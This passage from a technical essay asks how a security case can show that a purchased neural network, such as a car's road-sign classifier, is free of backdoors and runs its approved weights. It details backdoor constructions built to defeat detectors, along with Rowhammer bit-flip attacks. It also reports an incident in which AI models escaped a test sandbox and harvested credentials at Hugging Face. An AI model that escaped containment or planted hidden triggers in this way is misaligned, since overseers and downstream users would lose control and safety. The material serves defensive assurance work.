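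When attackers can add whole examples, further improvements to the defences may bring only modest gains. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) by using each example to train several models. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible. If so, tolerating much more poisoned data would mainly require models that need less data to learn.

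### Proving that the weights came from the declared data

A company that buys a finished network has to consider whether the supplier trained it on the declared data. The contractor in the *BadNets* experiments, for example, could have handed over a clean dataset along with backdoored weights. A supplier can use a proof of training to show that a stated training program, run on a stated dataset, produced these exact weights. The supplier first commits to the dataset by publishing a value, similar to a hash, that fixes its contents. As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains, the supplier then proves that it calculated each update correctly from the committed data and weights, and can combine these proofs into a single certificate for the whole run.

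The proof can be zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals only that the statement is true. The supplier can therefore keep the data secret, though *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that they must disclose the training procedure.

Such proofs take a lot of computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compares two earlier systems. One handled logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and needed 72 seconds and a 350-megabyte proof for a single pass through about 262,000 examples. The other handled a network with 10 million weights, the size of the road-sign network in the earlier example, but its developers published results for only one update, and a full training run can take many thousands. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes fine-tuning as the natural place to start,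 because the supplier can leave a large model fixed and prove only the training of a small addition.

Having an auditor repeat the training and compare the results takes less time and data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* uses this approach, which requires controlling for differences in how processors round numbers. In its comparison, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5. Scaling up the logistic regression system to the same job would take about 40 times as long and 10,000 times as much data. But the auditor has to see the training data, and the buyer has to trust the auditor.

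Another way to save money is to leave the individual training updates out of the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that a language model's committed weights reach a stated score on given texts, so the cost of the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run. Like a test report, such a proof can't rule out a backdoor.

Even a complete proof doesn't remove poisoned data from the declared dataset. If the dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, the supplier can truthfully prove that he trained on it, and the resulting weights will contain whatever those documents taught the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". The proof supports the narrower claim that the supplier used no undeclared examples and didn't edit the weights afterwards. It could also show that the supplier of a DPA system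 trained each model on its own part of the data, which the certificates assume.

If the supplier discloses the dataset, the buyer can look for poison with filters and provenance records, but otherwise the buyer has to rely on what the supplier chooses to prove about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* mentions protocols that certify statistical properties of hidden training data, but 250 poisoned items among 100 million would barely change an average.

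## Can a finished network be shown to contain no backdoor?

Proofs of training still take too much computation for most networks, so a car manufacturer that buys a road-sign network usually receives a weight file, a description of the layers and perhaps a test report. It never sees the training data. A good test score doesn't rule out a backdoor, so the manufacturer has to look for one in the weights or in how the network behaves on inputs the manufacturer chooses.

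IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop inspections for buyers in this position. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on image classifiers, object detectors, language models and several other kinds of network. The methods researchers have tried fall roughly into three groups.

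### Ways to inspect a network

An inspector can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign pictures from other classes to a given class, and repeats this for each class. Making the network label a stop sign "no entry" should require changing much of the picture. The method flags the network if a small patch makes it label every sign "speed limit" while every other class needs a far larger change. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) that Neural Cleanse can miss triggers spread over the whole picture, such as a slight warping.

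Reese and colleagues call reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, though it takes a lot of computation. It also gives reviewers a trigger to inspect. In a 2024 competition, the organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier and asked 100 people to identify the reconstructed triggers from a list of eight options. With a method from the TrojAI researchers, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain style applied to the picture.

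Text triggers are harder to reconstruct because there are so many possible phrases. One scanner lets a language model generate text freely, because it may reproduce poisoned examples it memorised in training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

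Inspectors can also compare activations, the values that a network's inner layers compute for each input. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one layer's activations, to recognise backdoor behaviour in language models. They measured the results by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker's response had come straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. But training a probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't supply.

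*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require the network's weights. It examines the candidate objects that a detector proposes before it discards duplicates. The inspector needs a few clean pictures and a count of how often each kind of object appeared in the training data. A supplier who planted a backdoor could lie about those counts.

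The remaining approach is to train a classifier on whole networks. The inspector collects many networks, some clean and some with deliberately planted backdoors, and reduces each to a list of features, such as the average and largest weight in every layer. The classifier learns which features distinguish the two groups. This method is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small networks and when the inspector has reference models. A large network with a simple task has more weights than it needs, and the traces of a backdoor are hard to find among them. Detection is easier if the supplier fine-tuned a public model, because the inspector can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed.

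### How often inspections are right

In each TrojAI detection round, NIST trained a set of clean and backdoored networks, gave the teams some of them to practise on and kept the rest secret for the test. NIST finalized the test networks before the teams submitted their detectors, so the attacks could not be tailored to any particular detector.

In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. The testers then tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, which worked at most 95% of the time. Scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, weaker backdoors made much less difference, with a median drop of under 0.05. A perfect score on one collection of networks is therefore poor evidence about a slightly different one. A less reliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker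 who has many chances to show the trigger.

ROC-AUC also gives no false-alarm rate, because it compares scores without setting a threshold. A manufacturer with one network needs a threshold, and it has to come from other people's networks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that flagged any fine-tuned language model that scored higher than a group of clean ones. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because they had learned in smaller steps than the models that set the threshold. With a correction for the size of the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. But with only six clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

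Results are weaker when the detector has little time and no information about the attack. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) reports on a contest in which teams had one minute of computing time to decide whether each image classifier had a backdoor. The winners were right 79% of the time and the tenth-placed team 65%. These figures combine missed backdoors with false alarms, which have very different consequences for a buyer.

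Some false alarms point to real weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that networks can develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An inspector who finds a small patch that makes the network classify every sign as "speed limit" may not be able to tell whether somebody planted the weakness. The manufacturer should reject the network either way, but the finding doesn't prove that the supplier was dishonest.

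A dishonest supplier can read the published detection methods, but many evaluations don't account for this. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which inspects small additions to language models, assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt and describes robustness against adaptive attackers as an open problem. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) does consider a supplier who knows the exact method, and notes that a supplier who suspects a test can deliver a clean model.

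Choudhary and colleagues designed their attack to defeat any efficient detector. They tested it against Neural Cleanse and two newer reconstruction methods on nine combinations of network and dataset, including German traffic signs. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

Even a supplier with no special attack could train several backdoored versions of a network, run a public detector on them, and deliver one that passes. If the detector catches 80% of backdoored networks and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An average detection rate is therefore weak evidence about the network that a dishonest supplier chooses to send.

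### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some networks, even better detectors can't show that there is no backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Let *h* be a network that an honest trainer produces and *h*′ one from a malicious trainer, who also keeps a secret key. With the key, he can take any input and change it slightly so that *h*′ gives a different answer. Now let *A* be any inspection program that examines a network and outputs 1 if it looks suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient *A*, the difference

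|Pr[*A*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. In plain terms, no practical inspection flags backdoored networks noticeably more often than clean ones. It follows that the two also have practically the same test accuracy, since measuring accuracy is an efficient inspection.

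The definition has a black-box version, in which *A* can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and a white-box version, in which *A* receives the complete network, including every weight.

### The signature construction

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one. The construction has three parts:

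1. The malicious trainer treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. In a picture, the signature could occupy the last digits of the pixel values, where changes are invisible.
2. He adds a calculation to the network that checks the signature while the rest of the network classifies the picture as usual.
3. If the signature is valid, the added calculation overrides the ordinary answer. Otherwise it has no effect.

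An inspector who submits pictures will practically never produce a valid signature, so the backdoored network will behave exactly like the original in these tests. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be added to any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones. However, the construction doesn't hide the added signature check, so an inspector with the weights might find it.

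A car's camera would also disturb the exact digits, so an attacker could hardly deliver a signature with a sticker on a sign. The attacker would need to alter the image between the camera and the network. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some disturbance.

### Backdoors hidden in the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the white-box result for much simpler networks, which have one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and leaves unchanged. The malicious trainer uses the prescribed training program and data but tampers with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to an input changes the network's output.

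For one type of network, telling the two distributions apart would mean solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers is based on these problems. For another type of network, telling the distributions apart would mean finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph. Nobody has proved that the lattice or graph problems are hard, but many researchers have tried and failed to solve them efficiently.

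In the white-box backdoors, the trainer adds the same pattern to every input they change, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers a single snapshot of the model, not a log of its activations over time, where a repeated pattern might show up. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that, in the lattice-based version, an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the backdoor's, so that backdoor gives its owner no special power.

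*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models. Newer results apply to networks more like those companies use, each under its own conditions.

| Result | Networks covered | What the inspector may have | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
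| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | All weights and the training data | The lattice or graph problem is hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | All weights | A problem related to the graph problem is hard, and the clean network used for comparison has noise added to its weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed, random first layer | All weights and unlimited computing time | The first layer compresses the input strongly, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much |

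Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, unlike the yellow square, lets its owner make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. For example, this might let one thing pass for another in a system that compares images.

### What follows for a claim of absence

Suppose an efficient check passes a share *p* of clean networks. If the backdoor is undetectable, the check also passes at least a share *p* − *ε* of backdoored networks, where *ε* is negligible. A check that never passes a backdoored network therefore has *p* ≤ *ε*, so it also rejects almost every clean one. For networks the theorem covers, no practical inspection can support the claim "this network contains no backdoor" if the supplier may be malicious and skilled.

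This limit applies whenever a manufacturer can only query a supplier's network, whatever the network's design. If the manufacturer has the weights of an ordinary road-sign network, the 2022 white-box result doesn't apply, but Choudhary and colleagues' result may. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular network has a backdoor, or that inspection can't catch a careless attacker.

The proofs also do not cover every poisoned dataset. They assume a malicious trainer who chooses the random numbers used in training or edits the network, and an outsider who posts doctored photographs can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning data would probably leave detectable traces.

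Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on attackers who rely on false labels. A backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If training on *m* labelled examples produces a network that follows the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training program. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, such as one that depends on well-hidden cryptography. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

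The defender still needs examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer rarely has before an attack. The proof is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker optimised using the secret rule.

A security case should therefore treat a backdoor planted by the supplier separately from one introduced by an outsider who poisoned the supplier's data. An inspection report is better evidence that the outsider's kind is absent than that the supplier's is. Addressing the supplier's kind requires evidence about how the network was trained, and even a proof of training would have to cover the source of the random numbers.

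### Claims that a case can still support

A manufacturer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Their example is a program that adds numbers, with wraparound at some maximum, and is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it for the sum of the two answers. An attacker who corrupted the answer to *x* + *y* can't predict these questions. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time (1 − 3 × 0.15), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

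The researchers prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow simple mathematical rules, such as linear functions and polynomials. The claim in an assurance case would be that the corrected answer is essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor. That answer could still be wrong. Recognising road signs from pixels also isn't obviously one of these tasks.

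Methods for removing backdoors from ordinary networks don't come with such a proof. TrojAI scored these methods by multiplying the fraction of the attack's success they eliminated by the fraction of the network's ability they preserved, so a perfect method would score 1. The best entry on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. An assurance case could claim that a method weakened certain known backdoors by a measured amount, but not that it eliminated an unknown one.

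Limiting the inputs that reach the network can help because an attacker has to deliver the trigger to activate a backdoor. If a network reads gauges in a locked control room, the assurance case can include the claim that only authorised staff can put anything in front of its camera. That claim would be false for a network that reads road signs, since anybody can put a sticker on a sign.

Software can also disturb triggers by running the network on several noisy copies of each input and averaging the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for networks with a numerical output, changes much smaller than the noise then have little effect. This supports the claim that no change below a certain size substantially alters the output. However, a supplier who knows the noise level can choose a trigger that makes a larger change, such as a yellow square. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a malicious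 trainer can corrupt the outputs all around a chosen input, so that averaging nearby outputs doesn't help.

Other software rejects suspicious inputs. *TED-LaST* (2025), which looks for unusual activations, sets its threshold to reject 5% of clean inputs. For a road-sign reader, that would be one sign in 20. *SpecGuard* (2026) flags requests on which a language model disagrees unusually often with the small helper model that speeds up its output. An attacker who knew the helper and trained against it kept the backdoor fully effective, but the detector still scored 0.920 on the same scale as ROC-AUC. A case can cite such results to claim that the filter stops a stated share of triggers from the attacks tested. (An independent monitor outside the network could also limit the harm from those that get through.)

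Retraining supports stronger claims if the manufacturer has trusted data, but a little fine-tuning is not enough. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some networks, but not reliably. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can convert any network into one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under ordinary training. Weights that never change would probably make an engineer suspicious, but subtler resistance might not. After fine-tuning, the assurance case can claim only that known triggers work less often.

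If the manufacturer instead trains a new network from its own random starting weights, it can claim that nothing in the supplier's weights affects the result. But it then has to support the same claims about data as any other developer, and it loses most of the benefit of buying a finished network.

Finally, engineers can try to prove a property for a limited set of triggers. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) combines image sampling with calculations that bound the network's output for every trigger within a stated limit. A successful result could support a claim such as "no patch of up to 3 by 3 pixels turns more than 90% of signs into 'speed limit'". The claim would not cover larger patches, or a small patch that works on 80% of signs. The bounds are pessimistic, so the calculation may fail to prove the claim even for a clean network. In that case the method searches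 for a trigger, and if it finds none, the claim remains undecided.

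## Can we show that the weights in use are the weights that were approved?

Every test, inspection and certificate applies to one particular set of weights, so the security case for a road-sign network must also show that the cars run the weights the manufacturer approved. This is easier to support than a claim about backdoors, because a program can compare two files exactly. But the weights pass through several computers before they reach the car, and some of those computers change the file on purpose. An attacker may also be able to alter the weights after the car has loaded them.

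### From the training server to the car's memory

The weights can change at six points:

1. **Registry.** The training team stores the finished file in a registry, which keeps every version of the company's models. An employee with write access, or an intruder with that employee's password, can replace a version.
2. **Download.** A company that uses somebody else's weights fetches them from a supplier or from a public hub, a website where anyone can publish models. It may fetch an impostor's file.
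3. **Conversion.** A tool shrinks the network and translates it for the chip in the car. This changes almost every number in the file, and a corrupted tool can add changes of its own.
4. **Update.** A server sends the converted file to the fleet. An intruder on that server can substitute another file.
5. **Storage.** The file stays in the car, perhaps for years, and somebody with physical access may be able to overwrite it.
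6. **Memory.** Whenever the car starts, it copies the weights into working memory. A change there alters the network's behaviour but leaves the stored file intact.

Memory is the easiest of these to overlook. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski et al., 2021) added run-time tampering to its list of attacks because the NIST taxonomy it started from covered only poisoning, misleading inputs and attempts to extract information.

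### How much damage a few bits can do

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits. In the common floating-point formats, some bits hold the number's digits and others, called the exponent, set its size. In the 16-bit version, switching the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.0173 becomes about 1,134. Switching the last digit bit changes the weight by less than 0.1%.

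Compressed networks often store weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which limits how far one flipped bit can move a weight. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed that this limit is not enough protection. In a simulated attack on an image classifier with about 93 million bits of weights, a search program chose which bits to flip. Flipping 13 bits reduced the classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Tests with random memory errors can therefore make a network look robust even though a few chosen errors would ruin its accuracy.

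A backdoor may be harder to notice than a fault that makes a car misread every sign, because it can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), flipping a single bit was enough to plant a backdoor in networks with 32-bit weights. On average, the backdoor worked on 99.6% of inputs with the trigger, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.06%. The test data included German traffic signs. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% with one flip in compressed networks, and no average loss of accuracy.

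An attacker can flip the bits using Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips. The chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and a program that accesses one row very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The program doesn't need permission to write to the neighbouring rows. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) describe their attack in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* as the first to plant a backdoor this way on actual hardware, from start to finish.

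Flipping a particular bit in memory is harder than choosing which bit to flip. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ROBBIN* that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, that their locations differ from chip to chip, and that hammering also flips unintended bits. They argue that earlier results, including those for the one-bit backdoor in 32-bit networks, typically reflect one favourable outcome on one device. They therefore designed each backdoor around the vulnerable cells of a particular chip. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, extended the approach to a processor whose built-in graphics unit reads the weights from shared memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, attacked the memory of a separate graphics card.

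| Study | Hardware | Effect | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Nvidia A6000 graphics card | One flip cut a classifier's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1% | A program on the same card, with error correction off |
| Roy and colleagues | Three DDR4 memory chips | Backdoors with close to 90% success; ordinary accuracy above 83% | A program on the same machine, the network's weights, and a survey of the chip's weak cells |
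| Wang and colleagues | Intel Core i7-8700 with built-in graphics | Backdoors with 88.9% average success; ordinary accuracy 86.3% on average | The same, plus the ability to pause the program that runs the network |

The hardware-specific backdoors are less subtle than the one-bit attacks. In Rakin and colleagues' tests, an undamaged version of one network that Roy and colleagues attacked scored about 92% on the same image collection. The backdoor may therefore have lowered that network's accuracy by several percentage points.

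The attack on the graphics card took about 30 minutes per network to make 50 attempts, each flipping a bit in a different weight. Eight attempts were usually enough to ruin the network. But of the four vulnerable bits that Lin and colleagues tried, two were in the part of a weight that stores its digits, and flipping them did almost nothing. They found no vulnerable bits on two other Nvidia cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

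All three attacks require the attacker to run a program on the machine. Any paying customer may be able to do this on a cloud service where several customers share a graphics card. A car does not normally run strangers' programs, so the attacker must first break in, for example through the navigation unit. The attack can then continue only if the attacker's program shares memory with the road-sign network. Engineers can block this path by giving the network its own computer. An intruder with full control of that computer doesn't need Rowhammer, because they can overwrite the weights directly.

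### Tampering on public hubs

Most developers will never see a memory attack, but many download weights from Hugging Face, a large public hub. MITRE's ATLAS database includes a case in which a researcher registered an account there in a company's name. Employees mistook it for the official account, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change. In 2026, somebody published a fake version of an OpenAI privacy tool on the hub, with a script that installed information-stealing software on Windows computers. This attack targeted users' computers and used the weights only to attract downloads.

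An intrusion into Hugging Face itself in July 2026 could have been far more serious, because an attacker who can change files on a hub might reach everyone who downloads them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the intruders were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests. They entered through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's computers, then collected passwords and keys for other systems.

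None of the published accounts reports that anyone altered hosted model files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models or datasets, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated this. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises later findings that no unauthorised change or package went out through the company's software supply chain. Dubach adds that finding no unauthorised package does not mean the intruders had no write access.

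Hugging Face described its own software packages as "verified clean" but reported only "no evidence of tampering" with its models, which gives a security case weaker support. The second phrase could mean that the company compared every model with a trusted copy, or that it searched its logs and saw nothing suspicious. A manufacturer that had recorded the hash of its downloaded file before July could settle the question for that file by downloading it again and comparing the hashes.

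### What a signature proves

A hash detects a change only if the recipient knows the correct value. If a hub publishes the hash next to the file, an intruder can replace both. The supplier's digital signature on the hash solves this problem.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a specification for signing models. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, a program first calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. The supplier then signs the whole manifest and puts the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. The recipient's program checks the signature first, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed ones, according to the documentation of the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*.

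The manifest covers every file because a model includes more than its weights. A road-sign network, for instance, also has a list of class names. Swapping "stop" and "speed limit" in that list would be as dangerous as a backdoor but would leave the weights unchanged.

OpenSSF points out that the team that deploys a large model is usually not the team that trained it, so the deploying team has to know whose signature to expect. Suppliers can sign with a company certificate, an ordinary pair of keys, or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to the signer's login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a model-signing tool that requires the person checking a model to state whose signature it should have. Otherwise, an impostor could sign a fake model under their own name and the signature would be valid. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped build the tool,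 reports that Nvidia's and Google's model hubs are adopting the model-signing specification.

A successful check supports the claim that these files are, bit for bit, the ones the holder of the key signed. A reviewer could raise several defeaters:

- **A stolen key.** The intruders at Hugging Face took credentials, and a signing key stored on the same system as the models could have been among them. Suppliers can reduce this risk by signing on a separate machine.
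- **An old version.** An intruder can send out last year's file, which has a known fault and a perfectly good signature. The car has to refuse any version older than the one it already has.
- **A check that nobody runs.** The file may be signed, but the download script may ignore the signature. Evidence for this claim should include a test in which engineers alter one bit and confirm that the car rejects the file.

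Even if the author answers all of these, a valid signature shows only that the file is the approved one, not that its weights are harmless. If poisoned training data created a backdoor in the weights, or the supplier planted one before signing, every car will still verify the file successfully and load the backdoor.

### When the file is supposed to change

Signatures work best for files that nobody should modify. But a road-sign network usually has to become smaller and faster before it runs in a car, and a hash of the original network can't be used to check the modified one.

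In the compression method that Rakin and colleagues used before their attack, a program finds the largest weight in each layer and divides its size into 127 equal steps. It then rounds every weight to the nearest step:

*q* = round(*w*/Δ), where Δ = max|*w*|/127

If the largest weight is 0.5, each step is about 0.0039, so a weight of 0.0173 rounds to 4 steps, or 0.0157, and the new file stores the 4. The other weights change in the same way, so the two files have completely different hashes, although the networks may classify almost every picture alike.

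The simplest solution is to convert the network to 8-bit form before approving it. The manufacturer tests and signs the 8-bit file, so the claim that the weights in use are the approved ones no longer depends on the original. The test reports must also come from the 8-bit network, because results for the original are only indirect evidence about the 8-bit version.

This is awkward for a manufacturer that sells ten models of car with different chips, because it has to approve ten files. It could instead approve the original and argue that each conversion was faithful. For plain rounding, a second computer can repeat the calculation and confirm that every *q* is correct. The comparison is exact, so it would detect a change to even one weight after conversion. This check is no longer possible in such a simple form if the developers retrain the network after rounding to recover lost accuracy,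 as Rakin and colleagues did for some of their networks. The conversion is then another round of training, and the assurance case needs evidence about the data and the program used.

Engineers may also compare how the two networks behave on a few thousand pictures. This can reveal a faulty conversion tool, but it can't rule out a malicious one, for the same reason that a test report can't rule out a backdoor.

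Sometimes a network doesn't take its final form until it starts. On the machine that Wang and colleagues attacked, standard software compiled the network for the graphics unit after loading it, so nobody outside the machine could have signed the compiled network in advance. The manufacturer can instead sign the weights and the compiler, and claim that approved software produced the running network from approved weights.

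### Checks when the car starts

Verifying a file's signature during an update can't detect later changes to the file in storage. Secure boot checks signatures every time the car starts. A small program built permanently into the chip verifies the signature of the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on. This protects the weights only if one of these programs also checks the weight file, which engineers may leave out because they think of it as data. If one does, secure boot supports the claim that the car started with approved software and weights.

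Remote attestation lets the car report to the manufacturer whether this happened. A protected part of the car's computer holds a secret key and records the hashes of the programs and weights as they load. The manufacturer sends the car a fresh random number, and the car replies with a message containing that number and the hashes, signed with the secret key. The random number stops an intruder from resending an old reply, as the counter does for lamp requests.

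Attestation supports the claim that a particular car had loaded a particular file when it took the measurement. After an update, the manufacturer can use this evidence to find out which cars still run the old network. A company that rents a network in the cloud could ask its provider for the same evidence. But the recorded hash would not reveal a bit that flips in memory after the measurement.

### Error-correcting memory

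Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit, in which case the memory "repairs" the wrong bit and passes on corrupted data without warning.

To defend the A6000 against their attack, Lin and colleagues recommended turning on this protection, which is off by default. They found that it uses 6.5% of the memory and makes machine-learning programs take 3% to 10% longer to run. Their attack produced only eight isolated bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested, so correcting single flips was enough to stop it.

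A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to cause about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the same type of card, compared with 16 in the earlier study. Across four types of card, with error correction off, they found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. When they attacked an A6000 with error correction on, the card had an error it could not repair about once an hour, and each error stopped all running programs until someone reset the card. They also took full control of the computer that housed the card, after four days of preparation and an attack that lasted less than two minutes.

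Lin and colleagues did not alter a network's weights in these tests with error correction on, but whoever controls the computer could. Their method caused no bit flips on the newer graphics memory they tried. They suggest stronger error-correcting codes, and memory that counts how often a program activates each row, though nobody has yet measured the overhead of this counting on graphics cards. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so they could miss a long attack.

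A security case can still use ordinary error correction to support the claim that isolated memory errors don't change the weights. For deliberate attacks, the author has to name the hardware and the attacks tested on it, and review the claim when a new attack appears. A case written in 2025 that relied on error correction to protect an A6000 would have needed revision by the summer of 2026. Keeping untrusted programs off the card is a more durable measure, because all these attacks depend on running one there.

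### Checks while the car is driving

The remaining option is to check the weights in memory repeatedly. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) cites several defences of this general kind, including HASHTAG, which uses hashes to detect faults while a network is running. A cryptographic hash detects practically every change that is still present when the program reads the weights. A simple sum would be faster to calculate, but an attacker could keep it the same by raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount.

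The weakness is delay. Suppose a full check takes one second. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres in that time (50,000 metres ÷ 3,600 seconds), so if the weights change just before a check begins, the car has travelled 14 metres before it notices. If they change just after the program has read them, the car finds out only at the end of the next check. Running the check continuously also takes up one processor. Running it less often saves computing time and lengthens the delay:

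| A new check starts every | Share of one processor | Longest delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100% | 2 seconds | 28 metres |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 11 seconds | 153 metres |
| 60 seconds | 1.7% | 61 seconds | 847 metres |

Engineers can shorten the delay by storing a separate hash for each block of weights, so the program can raise an alarm as soon as it reaches a bad block. With continuous checking, the longest delay is then about one second. An attacker who controls the timing could still alter the weights in a block and restore them before the program checks that block again.

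A check that needs less computation is to show the network a few pictures of signs whose correct readings are stored in the car. If accuracy has fallen from 80% to 0.1%, a handful of pictures will reveal it. But they will almost certainly miss a one-bit backdoor that lowers ordinary accuracy by 0.06%, since a change of that size affects fewer than one picture in a thousand.

Both methods depend on a checking program that works. An intruder who controls the computer running the neural network can switch off the program or change the hashes it compares against. The checker should therefore run on separate hardware that can read the weights but doesn't accept commands from the computer it checks. A Rowhammer attacker with fewer privileges would find it harder to replace a stored hash, because that would require flipping many specific bits.

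Repeated checks therefore support a claim with a time limit, such as "the car does not act on altered weights for more than two seconds". Whether this limit is acceptable depends on what the car can do in two seconds. The engineers could let it brake for a stop sign immediately but speed up for a new speed limit only after the next check passes. This delay would protect against a stop sign that the network misreads as "80", but not against one that it fails to detect.

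## Do standards and regulators ask for such a case?

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a security case for a car's electronics, but it was not written with neural networks in mind. Other rules that require a structured argument deal mostly with safety or conventional security, and rules that focus on attacks such as data poisoning generally don't require one.

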